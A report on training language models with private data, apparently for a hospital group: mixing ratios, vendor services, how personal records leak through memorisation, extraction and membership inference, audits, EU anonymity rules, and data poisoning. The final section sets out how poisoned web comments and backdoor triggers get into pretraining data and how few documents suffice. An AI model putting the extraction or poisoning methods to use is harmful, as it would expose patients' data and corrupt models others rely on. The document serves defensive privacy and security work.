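The fine-tuned Qwen model's MMLU score of 0.0038 means it had stopped giving answers the test can mark, since blind guessing among the four possible answers would score about 0.25. In an example published by AWS, the model returned an algebra question in the format for sorted comments, including a field for the customer's emotion. It may still have known plenty of algebra, so the low score may not be due to forgetting. Some of Nova's fall to 0.47 could have the same cause. If so, the 25% of Amazon's data may have helped mostly by keeping the model answering questions. Amazon's mixing datasets do include instruction-following and chat, according to AWS's documentation page *Nova Data Mixing*.

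AWS tried only one ratio, so this test can't show whether 5% general data would have done as well as 25%. It also never mixed general data into the Qwen run, so it's unclear whether Amazon's curated data is any better than ordinary public text. There were fewer test comments than categories, so the F1 scores reveal little about the rare categories. Even so, the collapse after training on customer data alone is large enough to take seriously, and it agrees with the Apple experiments. The five-point loss on the sorting task fits them less well. A mixed run needs more steps to get through the same private data, and AWS doesn't give the length of either run, so the mixed model may have had less training on sorting.

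### Private data from the start of pretraining

Most owners of private data add it last because they can only get a finished base model. Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* that this wastes scarce data. Their company, DatologyAI, prepares training data for other developers, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

Researchers took three specialised collections of about 300 million tokens each (chemistry, music in symbolic notation, and mathematical proofs) and pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens. In some runs, all of the text was general. In others, up to 5% came from one of the collections. At 5%, training went through the collection about 33 times. They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection until the loss on held-out text stopped falling.

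| Collection | Reduction in final loss | Saving in pretraining tokens | Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75 times fewer | 81% |
| Proofs | 1.5% | 1.56 times fewer | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40 times fewer | 23% |

The last column compares a small model trained on the specialised text from the start with a model three times its size that got the text only in fine-tuning. The small model was better at proofs. Chemistry gained least from early exposure, probably because the web already has a lot of chemistry. A separate experiment with Japanese translation supports that explanation, since early exposure helped more when the general text contained less Japanese.

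When Baek and colleagues mixed 10% or 20% general text into the music fine-tuning, the models that had been trained on music early still did better than those that had not. Kotha and Liang report a compatible result, that mixing general text into the second stage of training no longer helped when three-quarters of the code examples were placed in the first stage.

How much private data to include depends on the length of the run. Baek and colleagues split the held-out loss into the loss on the training text, which keeps falling, and the gap between the two, which keeps growing:

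$$L_{\text{test}}(T) = \underbrace{A\,T^{-a} + C}_{\text{loss on the training text}} + \underbrace{G\,T^{\,g}}_{\text{gap}},$$

where $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, $a$ and $g$ are positive, and all the constants except $A$ vary with the private share. Early on, the falling part dominates and a large share helps. Eventually the gap catches up. With music at 10% of the text, the held-out loss began to rise after somewhere between 50 and 70 billion tokens, or roughly 17 to 23 passes over the collection. Beyond 240 billion tokens, a share of 2% was better than 5%.

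Small collections reach that point quickly. Even if a collection of 3 million tokens makes up only 0.1% of a 200-billion-token run, the model sees it 67 times, and the early exposure can do more harm than good. With 30 million tokens of music, it was better to add the music only in the last 20 billion tokens of training, but with 3 million the model overfitted even then.

The hospital's 2 billion tokens are well above these sizes, but the group would have to pay for a whole pretraining run to use them this way. Baek and colleagues argue that a smaller specialised model is cheaper to operate, and they estimate that the saving covers the extra training cost after about a trillion tokens of use, 500 times the size of the illustrative archive. A busy commercial service might process that many tokens, but a hospital group probably wouldn't.

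The evidence on privacy is also incomplete. Baek and colleagues write that the surrounding general text keeps the model from memorising the specialised collection, even after tens of repetitions, but they measured average loss and never tried to extract training text from their models. A model could predict unseen notes very well on average and still reproduce one patient's phone number, because a single phone number hardly affects the average loss.

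### The ratio as a security setting

If a run has $T$ tokens and the private data has $D$, the number of passes over the private data is

$$\text{passes} = \frac{wT}{D}.$$

In the illustrative case the archive has 2 billion tokens and the continued pretraining run has 20 billion.

| Private share | Tokens drawn from the notes | Passes over the notes | Tokens of general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 billion | 1 | 18 billion |
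| 25% | 5 billion | 2.5 | 15 billion |
| 50% | 10 billion | 5 | 10 billion |
| 75% | 15 billion | 7.5 | 5 billion |
| 100% | 20 billion | 10 | none |

Raising the share of notes from a quarter to three-quarters therefore triples the number of times training goes over each note, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. That number is an average over the archive, and some text is repeated far more because clinicians often copy paragraphs from one note into the next. If a patient's history appears in 20 notes, training goes over it about 50 times at the lower share and 150 times at the higher one. Removing duplicates before training would reduce both numbers without changing the ratio of private to public data.

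An engineer who looks only at usefulness would pick the higher share. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for repeated text values 7.5 passes over the notes at about 12.5 billion tokens of fresh text, and 2.5 passes at just under 5 billion. The formula was fitted to models trained from random weights, so it's only a guide here, but the repetitions clearly have some value. The group has to decide how much of that value to give up for privacy. Whoever sets the ratio makes that decision, perhaps without knowing it. In Amazon's software, the ratio is a setting called customer_data_percent.

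A low percentage can be misleading, because the number of times training repeats the private data depends on the length of the run as much as on the share. If the group's notes made up just 1% of a 2-trillion-token pretraining run, training would go over them 10 times, four times as often as in the shorter run at 25%. A group that wanted to limit exposure could choose a maximum number of passes first and calculate the share from that. For example, a limit of two passes in a 20-billion-token run would cap the private share at 20%.

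Lowering the private share also creates a security risk if the group takes the additional general text from the web. At a 25% private share, it needs 15 billion tokens of general text, three times as much as at 75%, and using more web text gives anyone who wants to poison the model more places to plant malicious content.

### Nova Forge and Mistral Forge

Companies now sell this kind of training to organisations that couldn't run it themselves. Amazon's Nova Forge gives customers checkpoints, which are partly trained copies of its Nova models, from several stages of development. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* explains that a customer chooses a checkpoint, uploads its own data, mixes in datasets prepared by Amazon, and trains on Amazon's machines. The finished model runs as a private model on Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service. VentureBeat's *With Nova Forge AWS gives companies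 a path to build foundation-class models* reports that Nova 2 Lite was the only model available at launch and that Reddit used the service to build a moderation tool.

AWS argues that ordinary fine-tuning comes too late, because a fully trained model is hard to steer. This is a sales pitch, but Kotha and Liang provide some support for it. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards zero near the end of pretraining. When Kotha and Liang introduced specialised data before that decline, their small models used it 2.8 to 9.9 times as efficiently as in standard fine-tuning. They ask developers to release checkpoints from before the decline, which few downloadable models include.

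The French developer Mistral AI announced a similar service, Forge, on 17 March 2026. *Introducing Forge* lists pretraining on large internal datasets, later training for particular tasks, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Early partners include the chipmaker ASML, the telecoms company Ericsson and the European Space Agency. The product page, *Forge*, also lists LoRA adapters and a system that tracks every version of the models and datasets, so that customers can revert to an earlier one. Reverting would help the hospital group remove a record, though the group would still have to repeat any training done since the earlier version.

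Customers can run Forge in their own data centres. In VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*, Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, says that Mistral then sees none of their data. Mistral charges these customers a licence fee instead of charging for computing, with optional fees for preparing data and for Mistral researchers who work alongside the customer's staff. Keeping the data on site avoids one of the confidentiality problems that Tramèr and colleagues raise, but the finished model might still reveal private data to its users.

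Forge customers build on Mistral's existing open-weight models, which have already been trained on public text, according to a TechCrunch report reproduced in BusinessGhana's *Mistral bets on build your own AI as it takes on OpenAI* and The Indian Express' *Mistral targets enterprise market with new 'Forge' platform for custom AI models* (2026). Yet several press reports, including these two, describe Forge as a way to train models "from scratch", which literally means starting from random weights, with no earlier training.

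Mistral's announcement does not use the phrase. Its general sales page, *Custom model training*, offers everything "from fine tuning to full pre-training", which could include starting from random weights. But Salamanca told VentureBeat that Forge works with Mistral's own models for now, and the work for Ericsson customised Codestral, Mistral's existing model for writing code, to translate an old internal programming language. The French trade publication LeMagIT, in *Forge*, calls the service fine-tuning and retraining. Most customers are probably doing continued pretraining, since few have enough text to train a capable model from random weights.

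A customer's model inherits whatever Mistral or Amazon put into the base model, including any personal information and poisoned pages, although the headlines might suggest that it contains only the customer's own data. It might also inherit other people's private data, such as licensed collections or users' conversations. The developer's European summary, if there is one, should mention these private sources, but even a complete list of sources would not show how many times the developer trained the model on each one.

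## How private text leaks from the finished model

Whether someone can extract a record from a trained model depends largely on how often the model trained on it and how well the rest of the data predicts its contents. If thousands of notes contain the same sentence about chest pain, the model can learn the sentence without storing anything about a particular patient, but to learn a patient's phone number it has to store information specific to that patient.

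### Why training stores particular records

A model that has learned what phone numbers look like, but not a particular patient's number, gives each digit of that number a probability of about 1 in 10. This adds $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ to the loss per digit, or about 23 for a ten-digit number. Other patients' notes don't help predict the digits, so the model can lower this part of the loss only by memorizing the number.

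In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with invented job applications. They trained models to give each applicant's "portal number", which they calculated from details in the application using a hidden rule. The models learned the rule and memorised almost nothing when it was simple, but when it was too complicated to learn, the models linked each number to the applicant's name and ID instead. The applications were otherwise identical, so the difference in memorisation came from how hard the numbers were to work out.

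Models tend to learn shared patterns first and the details of single records later. Stopping when the loss on held-out text is lowest therefore prevents much of the memorisation, but it protects rare strings least. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues showed why by putting 20 unusual examples into a training set of 2,000. The answer to each unusual example was a random four-digit number that did not appear in the input. When they trained a model on the unusual examples alone, the held-out loss stopped improving after one pass, because there was nothing general to learn. In the full set, the ordinary examples kept the held-out loss improving for several more passes, and the model memorised the random numbers more firmly on each one. The same applies to a phone number in an otherwise ordinary clinical note. Higher learning rates and smaller training sets also increased memorisation.

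Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how repetition affects leakage. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1 to 50 times, in a fine-tuning set of about 83,000 examples. They trained adapters on four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters for three passes over the data, then gave each model the text that preceded a planted detail and checked whether the detail appeared in its output.

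Llama 3.2 1B reproduced 16% of the details with five copies, 64% of those with ten and 95% of those with twenty. Gemma 2 2B reproduced 88% at ten copies, while Gemma 3 1B reproduced only 8% at twenty and 62% at fifty. Some details might have been easier to memorise, so Noor and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 on the same 50 details, varying the number of copies. It reproduced none of them with one copy, 36% with five, 90% with ten and 98% with fifty.

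The test favoured the attacker because the training examples were requests to fill in exactly these missing details, and the attack repeated the request. Clinical notes rarely have that form. Still, the illustrative hospital group has reason to worry, because at a 25% private share, a history copied into 20 notes would be repeated about 50 times, compared with 30 times for ten copies over three passes.

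### Membership inference

For membership inference, the attacker needs the text in question, or a good guess at it. A low loss is weak evidence that the training data included it, because some text is easy for any model to predict. The attacker gets a better answer by comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model:

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)} = L_{\text{base}}(x) - L_{\text{tuned}}(x),$$

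where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$, and each $L$ is a model's average loss per token on it. These invented passages of 20 tokens show how the comparison works:

| Illustrative passage | Loss, base model | Loss, fine-tuned model | $r$ | Likelihood ratio for the whole passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual psychiatric history, in the training data | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | about 485 million |
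| Unusual psychiatric history, not in the training data | 3.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 | about 3,000 |
| Standard discharge wording, not in the training data | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | about 400 |

An attacker who looked only at the fine-tuned model would pick the standard wording, which has the lowest loss, but one who used the ratio would pick the right passage. All three ratios are above 1, though, because training on the hospital's notes makes the model better at predicting any note from that hospital. So the attacker needs a threshold, and can set one by scoring notes that were certainly not in the training data, such as those clinicians wrote after training ended. A threshold of $r = 0.7$ would work here.

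Researchers usually summarise such an attack by its AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random training record higher than a random one from outside the training set. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Anyone can download the base model for the comparison, but an attacker with similar data can do better. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) also tried a stronger attack that uses a shadow model, a second model that the attacker fine-tunes in the same way as the target but on other records from the same source. An employee with access to part of the archive could build one much more easily than an outsider could.

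### Adapters, full fine-tuning and familiar data

Marek and colleagues adapted Pythia 1B, a model trained on the Pile, to several datasets. Three came from parts of the Pile (books, code and the Enron emails), so they closely resembled the pretraining data. The other two were chat dialogues and German Wikipedia articles. They trained each method to a similar held-out loss, so that a method couldn't look safer just because it had learned less. Without any formal privacy protection, the average AUCs were:

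| Training method | Attack | Less familiar data | Data from the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Comparison with the base model | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| LoRA adapter | Comparison with the base model | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Full fine-tuning | Shadow model | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LoRA adapter | Shadow model | 0.93 | 1.00 |

Training an adapter leaked less than full fine-tuning on unfamiliar data, especially under the weaker attack, which compares the adapted model with the base model. On the chat dialogues, that attack had an AUC of 0.51, while the shadow-model attack had an AUC of 0.86. A developer who ran only the weaker attack would have concluded that the model leaked nothing.

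Adapters can also leak whole strings. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA resisted their extraction tests, but Noor and colleagues used only LoRA, and their Llama model still reproduced 95% of the details when the training data contained twenty copies. An adapter has less room to store records, which reduces the risk, but a few megabytes of weights can still hold many phone numbers.

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the trained model, and a smaller value of epsilon means a stricter limit. The benchmark's main claim is that, at the same epsilon, private data leaks more when it resembles the pretraining data. At an epsilon of 8, the shadow-model attack averaged 0.78 on data from the Pile and 0.73 on the other two datasets. Marek and colleagues attribute the difference to resemblance because text that had been in the pretraining data leaked no more than similar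 text that hadn't (0.76 and 0.77 for two sets of books).

Two unfamiliar datasets, one of them in another language, aren't enough to establish this as a general rule. The chat dialogues averaged 0.78, the same as the data from the Pile, so the whole gap comes from the German articles. Which kind of data leaks more also depends on the training method. Familiar data leaked more with adapters (0.71 against 0.64), but less when Marek and colleagues trained only the last layer of the model (0.70 against 0.87).

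The unprotected adapters show a larger difference, at least when the attacker has only the base model. A base model trained on plenty of medical text should be more useful to the hospital group, but if the pattern holds for such text, notes added through an adapter might be easier to detect. The group can at least avoid assuming that a given epsilon is equally safe for every combination of model and data.

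### Extraction

An attacker who wants the text itself starts with a prefix, such as "The patient's phone number is", and has the model continue it. The attacker can take the most likely token at every step or sample many continuations. Researchers then check whether any of the results are real by searching the training data. A real attacker can't do this, so they have to rank the candidates by probability or test them, for instance by calling the number.

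In *CTIGuardian*, Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) used a simple attack to extract sensitive details from Llama 2 7B, which they had fine-tuned on reports about cyberattacks. They removed the sensitive details from the training text, used what was left as prefixes, and had the model generate up to 256 tokens from each. The output contained 12% to 22% of the sensitive items, depending on the category and dataset. These items included IP addresses, email addresses, port numbers and software versions. The figures probably overstate the leakage from fine-tuning because they don't subtract what the model could already guess. For example, it could produce port 80, the standard port for web traffic, without having seen the reports.

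In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) took medical and legal questions from Reddit, gave the people who asked them invented names and personal details, and added follow-up tasks such as drafting an email to a doctor. Because the details were invented, the base model couldn't have memorised them in pretraining. Furukawa and Oprea then fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5 7B on the conversations. This kind of training usually computes the loss only on the model's answers, so they made sure the details appeared there as well as in the users' questions.

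Their attacker knows a person's name and can see the probability of each token. The attack keeps many partial answers alive at once, since a correct answer may begin with an unlikely token. For example, "12/1" may look like a better start to a date than "12/3", even if the full date "12/31" is more probable than "12/11". For cities and dates of birth, the attack then ranks each finished candidate $c$ by

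$$s(c) = \log p(c \mid \text{prompt about this person}) - \log p(c \mid \text{generic prompt}).$$

This is the same idea as the comparison in membership inference, but it uses two prompts to one model instead of two models, so the attacker doesn't need the base model. The subtraction lowers the ranking of cities the model would suggest for anybody.

An attempt counted as a success if the right answer was among the top 50 candidates. On the medical data, the success rates before and after fine-tuning were:

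| Detail | Attacker knows only the name | Attacker also has the record with personal details removed |
|---|---|---|
| City | 11.1% before, 15.7% after | 8.0% before, 22.6% after |
| Email address | 7.9% before, 15.9% after | 9.0% before, 20.8% after |
| Date of birth | 0% before, 0.2% after | 0% before, 2.6% after |

The base model did fairly well on email addresses because many of them are based on the person's name. Fine-tuning roughly doubled its success. An attacker who knew only the name and the general style of the training data found cities and email addresses about as often as one who had the redacted record.

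Fifty guesses is a generous limit. A list of 50 possible cities is of little use to an attacker, though an attacker could try every address on a list of 50 email addresses. With a name and only five guesses, the attack found 4.6% of the email addresses, compared with 2.5% before fine-tuning. This is a modest rate for any one person, but if an archive holds details of a million patients, two extra percentage points would let an attacker find the addresses of 20,000 more people.

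Keeping the weights secret doesn't prevent the attack. Furukawa and Oprea also fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they could access only through Google's servers. The service returned the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, so they used a simpler attack. When they had only a name, the success rate within 50 guesses rose from 5.5% to 13.2% for email addresses and from 2.9% to 8.1% for cities.

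Larger models leaked more in their experiments. Fine-tuning did not raise the success rate for guessing email addresses within five tries in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but raised it by 4.8 percentage points in the 7-billion model and 13.8 points in the 14-billion model. But they used the same training settings for every size. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that on student essays the largest model memorised the most when all sizes shared a learning rate, and the least when they lowered its rate. The hospital group can't change the size of a base model it has already chosen, but it can use the lowest learning rate that still gives good results.

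### Personal data from pretraining

Later training does little to remove the personal data that a model inherits from its base model. Marek and colleagues found that most methods of adapting Pythia removed very few of the passages it had memorised from the Pile.

Fine-tuning can even bring back personal data that a model no longer reveals when asked. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with GPT-2 Medium, a small older model. They first trained it on pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, then on Wikipedia text. After the second round of training, it gave the right address for 42 of 100 test names.

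The attacker in this experiment has the weights but no real addresses. The attacker asks the model for people's email addresses, keeps the 50 answers the model rates as most probable, and trains an adapter on them. Many of these answers are wrong, but training on them still let the attacker recover 63 of the 100 addresses. Across six models, the attack recovered 6 to 21 more addresses per 100.

The attack's gain depended on the models' earlier exposure to the addresses, not just on learning how Enron addresses look. When Li and colleagues attached the same adapters to a matching copy of GPT-2 that had never seen the 100 addresses, it got 13 right both before and after. The attack also worked when the names used to train the adapter included none of the people in the original data, with a gain of 15 addresses. Training a model to give addresses seems to make the ones it saw earlier easier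 to extract.

The effect weakened sharply when Li and colleagues used random pairings in place of real names and addresses, which suggests that it depends partly on regularities such as an address built from a surname. It almost disappeared when they had already used a training method designed to suppress the addresses. They also taught the models the addresses in a separate stage of training, whereas in real pretraining addresses appear among billions of other tokens.

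The fine-tuning was a deliberate attack, so the experiment doesn't show that a hospital would revive strangers' email addresses by accident. It could happen, since clinical notes and letters contain many pairs of names and contact details, and Li and colleagues cite earlier research that revived personal data by training on genuine pairs. The more direct lesson concerns the release of weights. If the group trained its model on public text until it stopped reciting patients' details, and then published the weights, someone else might be able to undo that with an adapter. (Attackers can also tamper with a base model beforehand to make it leak more of what it later learns.)

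### Removing duplicates and identifiers

The easiest protection is to remove repeated text before training. The experiments with planted details suggest that cutting twenty copies to one would reduce the chance of extraction from Llama from near certainty to almost zero. But software that looks for identical documents will miss a history that clinicians pasted into twenty otherwise different notes, so the group would need to compare passages rather than whole documents. Even then, a patient's phone number may appear legitimately in every letter about that patient. Batan Arachchige and colleagues had a similar problem with common ports and software versions, which they couldn't deduplicate without making the model less useful.

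Removing duplicates also doesn't prevent several passes over the archive from repeating each document, and even a document with a single copy isn't necessarily safe from membership inference. In one test by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, each patient's identifier occurred in exactly one training example, but the models still memorised some links between identifiers and diagnoses.

Developers can also remove names and identifiers, a step researchers call scrubbing. Scrubbing is good at finding strings with a fixed format, such as email addresses. Furukawa and Oprea tried Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool that replaces personal details with labels such as "PERSON". It missed nearly half of the mentions of locations. It also removed medication quantities that it mistook for dates of birth, which in a hospital would damage the information the model is supposed to learn.

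Scrubbing also made the model write the labels itself, even when a user had supplied the real details and wanted them in a letter. In tasks that needed personal details, the original model never did this, but the scrubbed one did it in 36% of the medical cases and 15% of the legal ones. Its overall predictions were only slightly worse, so an engineer who checked just the average loss might not notice the problem.

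Even after every identifier is removed from a text, the remaining details can reveal who it is about. A note about a teacher with a rare blood disease who gave birth to twins in a small town may identify her to anyone who lives there.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a list of what is sensitive. They train a reference model on half of the training data, then train the model for release on the other half, with a penalty whenever it gives a token much more probability than the reference model does. A token that both models predict well probably follows a pattern found in many records, while one that only one model predicts well probably comes from a particular record. On the training set with 20 random numbers, the method brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model and barely raised the loss. However, it offers no formal guarantee, and the released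 model learns directly from only half of the data. Nobody has yet tested the method against an attacker who adapts to it.

### Audits with planted strings

Before releasing a model, a developer can measure leakage with canaries, which are invented strings planted in the training data for the purpose. The developer creates a large set of similar strings, such as random phone numbers, plants some of them and holds back the rest. After training, the developer ranks each planted string against the held-back ones by the probability that the model gives it. The usual score is called exposure:

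$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank}).$$

With 1,024 candidates, a planted string that ranks first has an exposure of 10, and one that ranks 512th has an exposure of 1. If the model had learned nothing about the planted strings, their ranks would be random and the average exposure would be about 1.44.

The advantage of canaries is that the developer knows exactly which text the model was trained on and how often it appeared. The hospital group could plant invented phone numbers in fake notes, with different numbers appearing 1, 5, 10 and 20 times, and find out roughly how often a number can appear before its own model memorises it. It would have to plan this before training. The fake notes should also closely resemble the real ones, because a canary in an unusual sentence may be easier or harder to memorise than a real patient's number.

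A developer can't tell from an exposure score which real details an attacker could obtain. Noor and colleagues tested whether exposure and two other scores could predict which planted details the models would reproduce. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, exposure and a score based on the loss both reached 0.69. A recent membership inference method reached only 0.54, although it had scored above 0.96 at recognising training data in several models from a related set of experiments. A developer therefore needs to attempt extraction as well as measure likelihoods. A failed attempt is evidence only about the prompts and sampling methods the developer tried, and an attacker may find better ones.

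Averages are a particular danger in these audits. Suppose that 1% of the group's 5 million notes are completely exposed, so that they always score higher than outside notes, and that the other 99% are indistinguishable from them. The AUC would be

$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.5 = 0.505.$$

An attacker could confirm that 50,000 notes were in the training data even though the attack's overall results look like guessing. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite a real case from medical imaging, in which an audit could tell almost perfectly whether some patients' data had been used in training, although the attack as a whole barely beat chance. The most exposed patients came disproportionately from under-represented groups. Similarly, in their own experiment, the model memorised nearly all of the 20 random numbers while its average loss looked healthy.

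The hospital group should therefore report results for its most exposed records as well as the average. One useful measure is the share of training notes that score higher than 99.9% of outside notes. The group should calculate this separately for each department and for patients with rare conditions, because notes from a small psychiatric unit could leak badly without affecting the figure for the whole archive.

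### When a model counts as personal data

If someone can recover patients' details from a model, European regulators may treat the model itself as personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain such data through queries, even unintentionally. Regulators must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The opinion lists membership inference and the reproduction of training text among the attacks that a developer should test for, but it sets no numerical limit.

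By that standard, the hospital group couldn't declare its model anonymous just because the weights are numbers. If the model isn't anonymous, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to it. The group would then need a legal basis for storing, using or sharing it, and patients could have rights over it. In some circumstances, these include the right to have their data erased, which usually requires retraining the model.

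In July 2026 the EDPB adopted new draft general rules on anonymity, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). According to Mondaq's *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation* (2026), the risk of identification doesn't have to be zero under the draft, but it must be "insignificant in reality". Data passes the draft's basic test if nobody can single out one person's record, link it to the same person's record elsewhere, or infer anything specific and meaningful from it, according to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026). Data that fails may still be anonymous, but its owner has to assess it further. These criteria fit a table of patient records better than a model's weights, so developers will have to interpret how they apply to models.

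Mondaq's *The EDPB’s Anonymisation Standard* (2026) concludes that, under the draft, removing names and other identifiers will rarely be enough to make data anonymous. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft from the same month, confirms that the GDPR applies when developers collect personal data from public websites, so the makers of base models have obligations too. The web scraping guidelines recommend that developers filter out some kinds of data before or after collection.

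Under the anonymisation draft, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. If the hospital group sent coded patient records to a university that had no realistic way to identify anyone, the data might be anonymous for the university while still being personal for the group. That argument would fail for a model that produces patients' names alongside their phone numbers, since anyone who received the model could identify them.

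It would also fail for a company that trains the model on the group's behalf. Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) points out that under the draft, a contractor who processes data on a client's instructions must judge anonymity from the client's position. If the group can identify its patients, the notes are personal data for the contractor too, even if the contractor's staff cannot identify anyone. The consultation runs until 30 October 2026, so this rule may change. If it stays, contract clauses that let a vendor reuse "anonymised" customer data to improve its own products would not cover the group's notes.

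## How poisoned data plants hidden behaviour

Anyone who can get text into the training data has some influence over the model, even if they never see the rest of that data. A stranger who posts comments on websites may influence a base model, and a contractor who types up dictation for the illustrative hospital group may influence what the group's model learns from its notes. Most research on data poisoning concerns backdoors, which leave the model's behaviour normal until a trigger appears in the input.

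### From a web page to a base model

A poisoned page affects a base model only if a crawler collects it and the developer's filters let it through. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often comments posted on other people's websites would meet both conditions. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections, replaced the comments with their own text, and ran the pages through the software used to build Dolma 3, an open training corpus, so they posted nothing on real sites.

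| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The software that extracts the text keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rule-based filters, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

The filters remove most of these pages, but rarely because of the planted text. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments. The filters assess each page as a whole, so a hostile comment under a well-written article gets through with the article.

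The 0.13% figure is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, which is 0.067%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages would have to try about 190,000 pages at random, or far fewer if they skipped pages without comments. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could reach that many pages. They may be overestimating the risk, because a saved page doesn't show whether the site blocks spam. They also sampled only pages that a crawler had already collected, whereas a real attacker would waste effort on pages that no crawler visits. The same analysis ruled out online advertisements as a route, because the saved page contains only the code that fetches the advertisement.

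Attackers can also target well-known sources. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, describes two ways to do this. Wikipedia publishes snapshots on a known schedule, so an attacker can make malicious edits shortly before a snapshot, leaving editors no time to undo them. Research that the agencies cite suggests an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. An attacker can also buy lapsed web domains that a dataset still lists, and $60 would buy enough of them to attack one image dataset.

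The developer then pretrains a model on the corpus and publishes the weights. The hospital group downloads them and trains the model further on its notes. The group never receives the poisoned page, so it can't search for it.

### Triggers and why ordinary tests miss them

*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) divides triggers into fixed strings, such as a meaningless pair of letters, and concepts, such as a topic or a style of sentence. *Lethe* (2025) points out that some backdoors need several separate strings to appear together, so a user is unlikely to activate one by accident. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was scattered across a conversation, and other research in which fine-tuning the model was itself the trigger. This last kind is a particular problem for owners of private data.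 The hospital group could test a base model thoroughly, find nothing wrong, and then activate the backdoor by training the model on its notes.

Ordinary tests miss backdoors because the people who write the tests don't know the trigger. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Even then, one strange answer among 10,000 would probably look like a random error.

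Poisoning is easier to notice when it isn't aimed at a particular behaviour. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) tested this kind of poisoning, corrupting a larger share of the training text than backdoor attacks usually need. The models became measurably worse at predicting clean text, and the damage grew with the share of poisoned text. A backdoor avoids this damage because it changes the model's predictions only where the trigger appears.

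### How many poisoned documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models from random weights to test whether an attack's success depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. Researchers used to measure poison this way, which implied that larger models should be safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to supply more poison.

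Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount of text. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the data and trained every combination three times. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger.

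The researchers measured the attack's success by giving each model 300 prompts with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of its output. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so random text has a high perplexity. Text was visibly damaged at an increase of 50. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed at every size with 100.

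The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training text varied more than twentyfold:

| Model | Training tokens | Share that was poison |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion parameters | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

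Supplying 0.1% of the largest model's training text, a share earlier researchers had assumed, would have taken the attacker about 155,000 documents of this length.

The number of poisoned documents probably matters more than their percentage of the training data because the clean text never contains the trigger. Training on another billion clean tokens does little to change what the model predicts after the trigger. Souly and colleagues add that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

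In a second set of experiments, the hidden behaviour was switching from English to German. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained copy of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and continued its pretraining with poison at rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. Phrases that looked similar to the trigger didn't set off the backdoor. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch (the group of examples processed before each adjustment to the weights), perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

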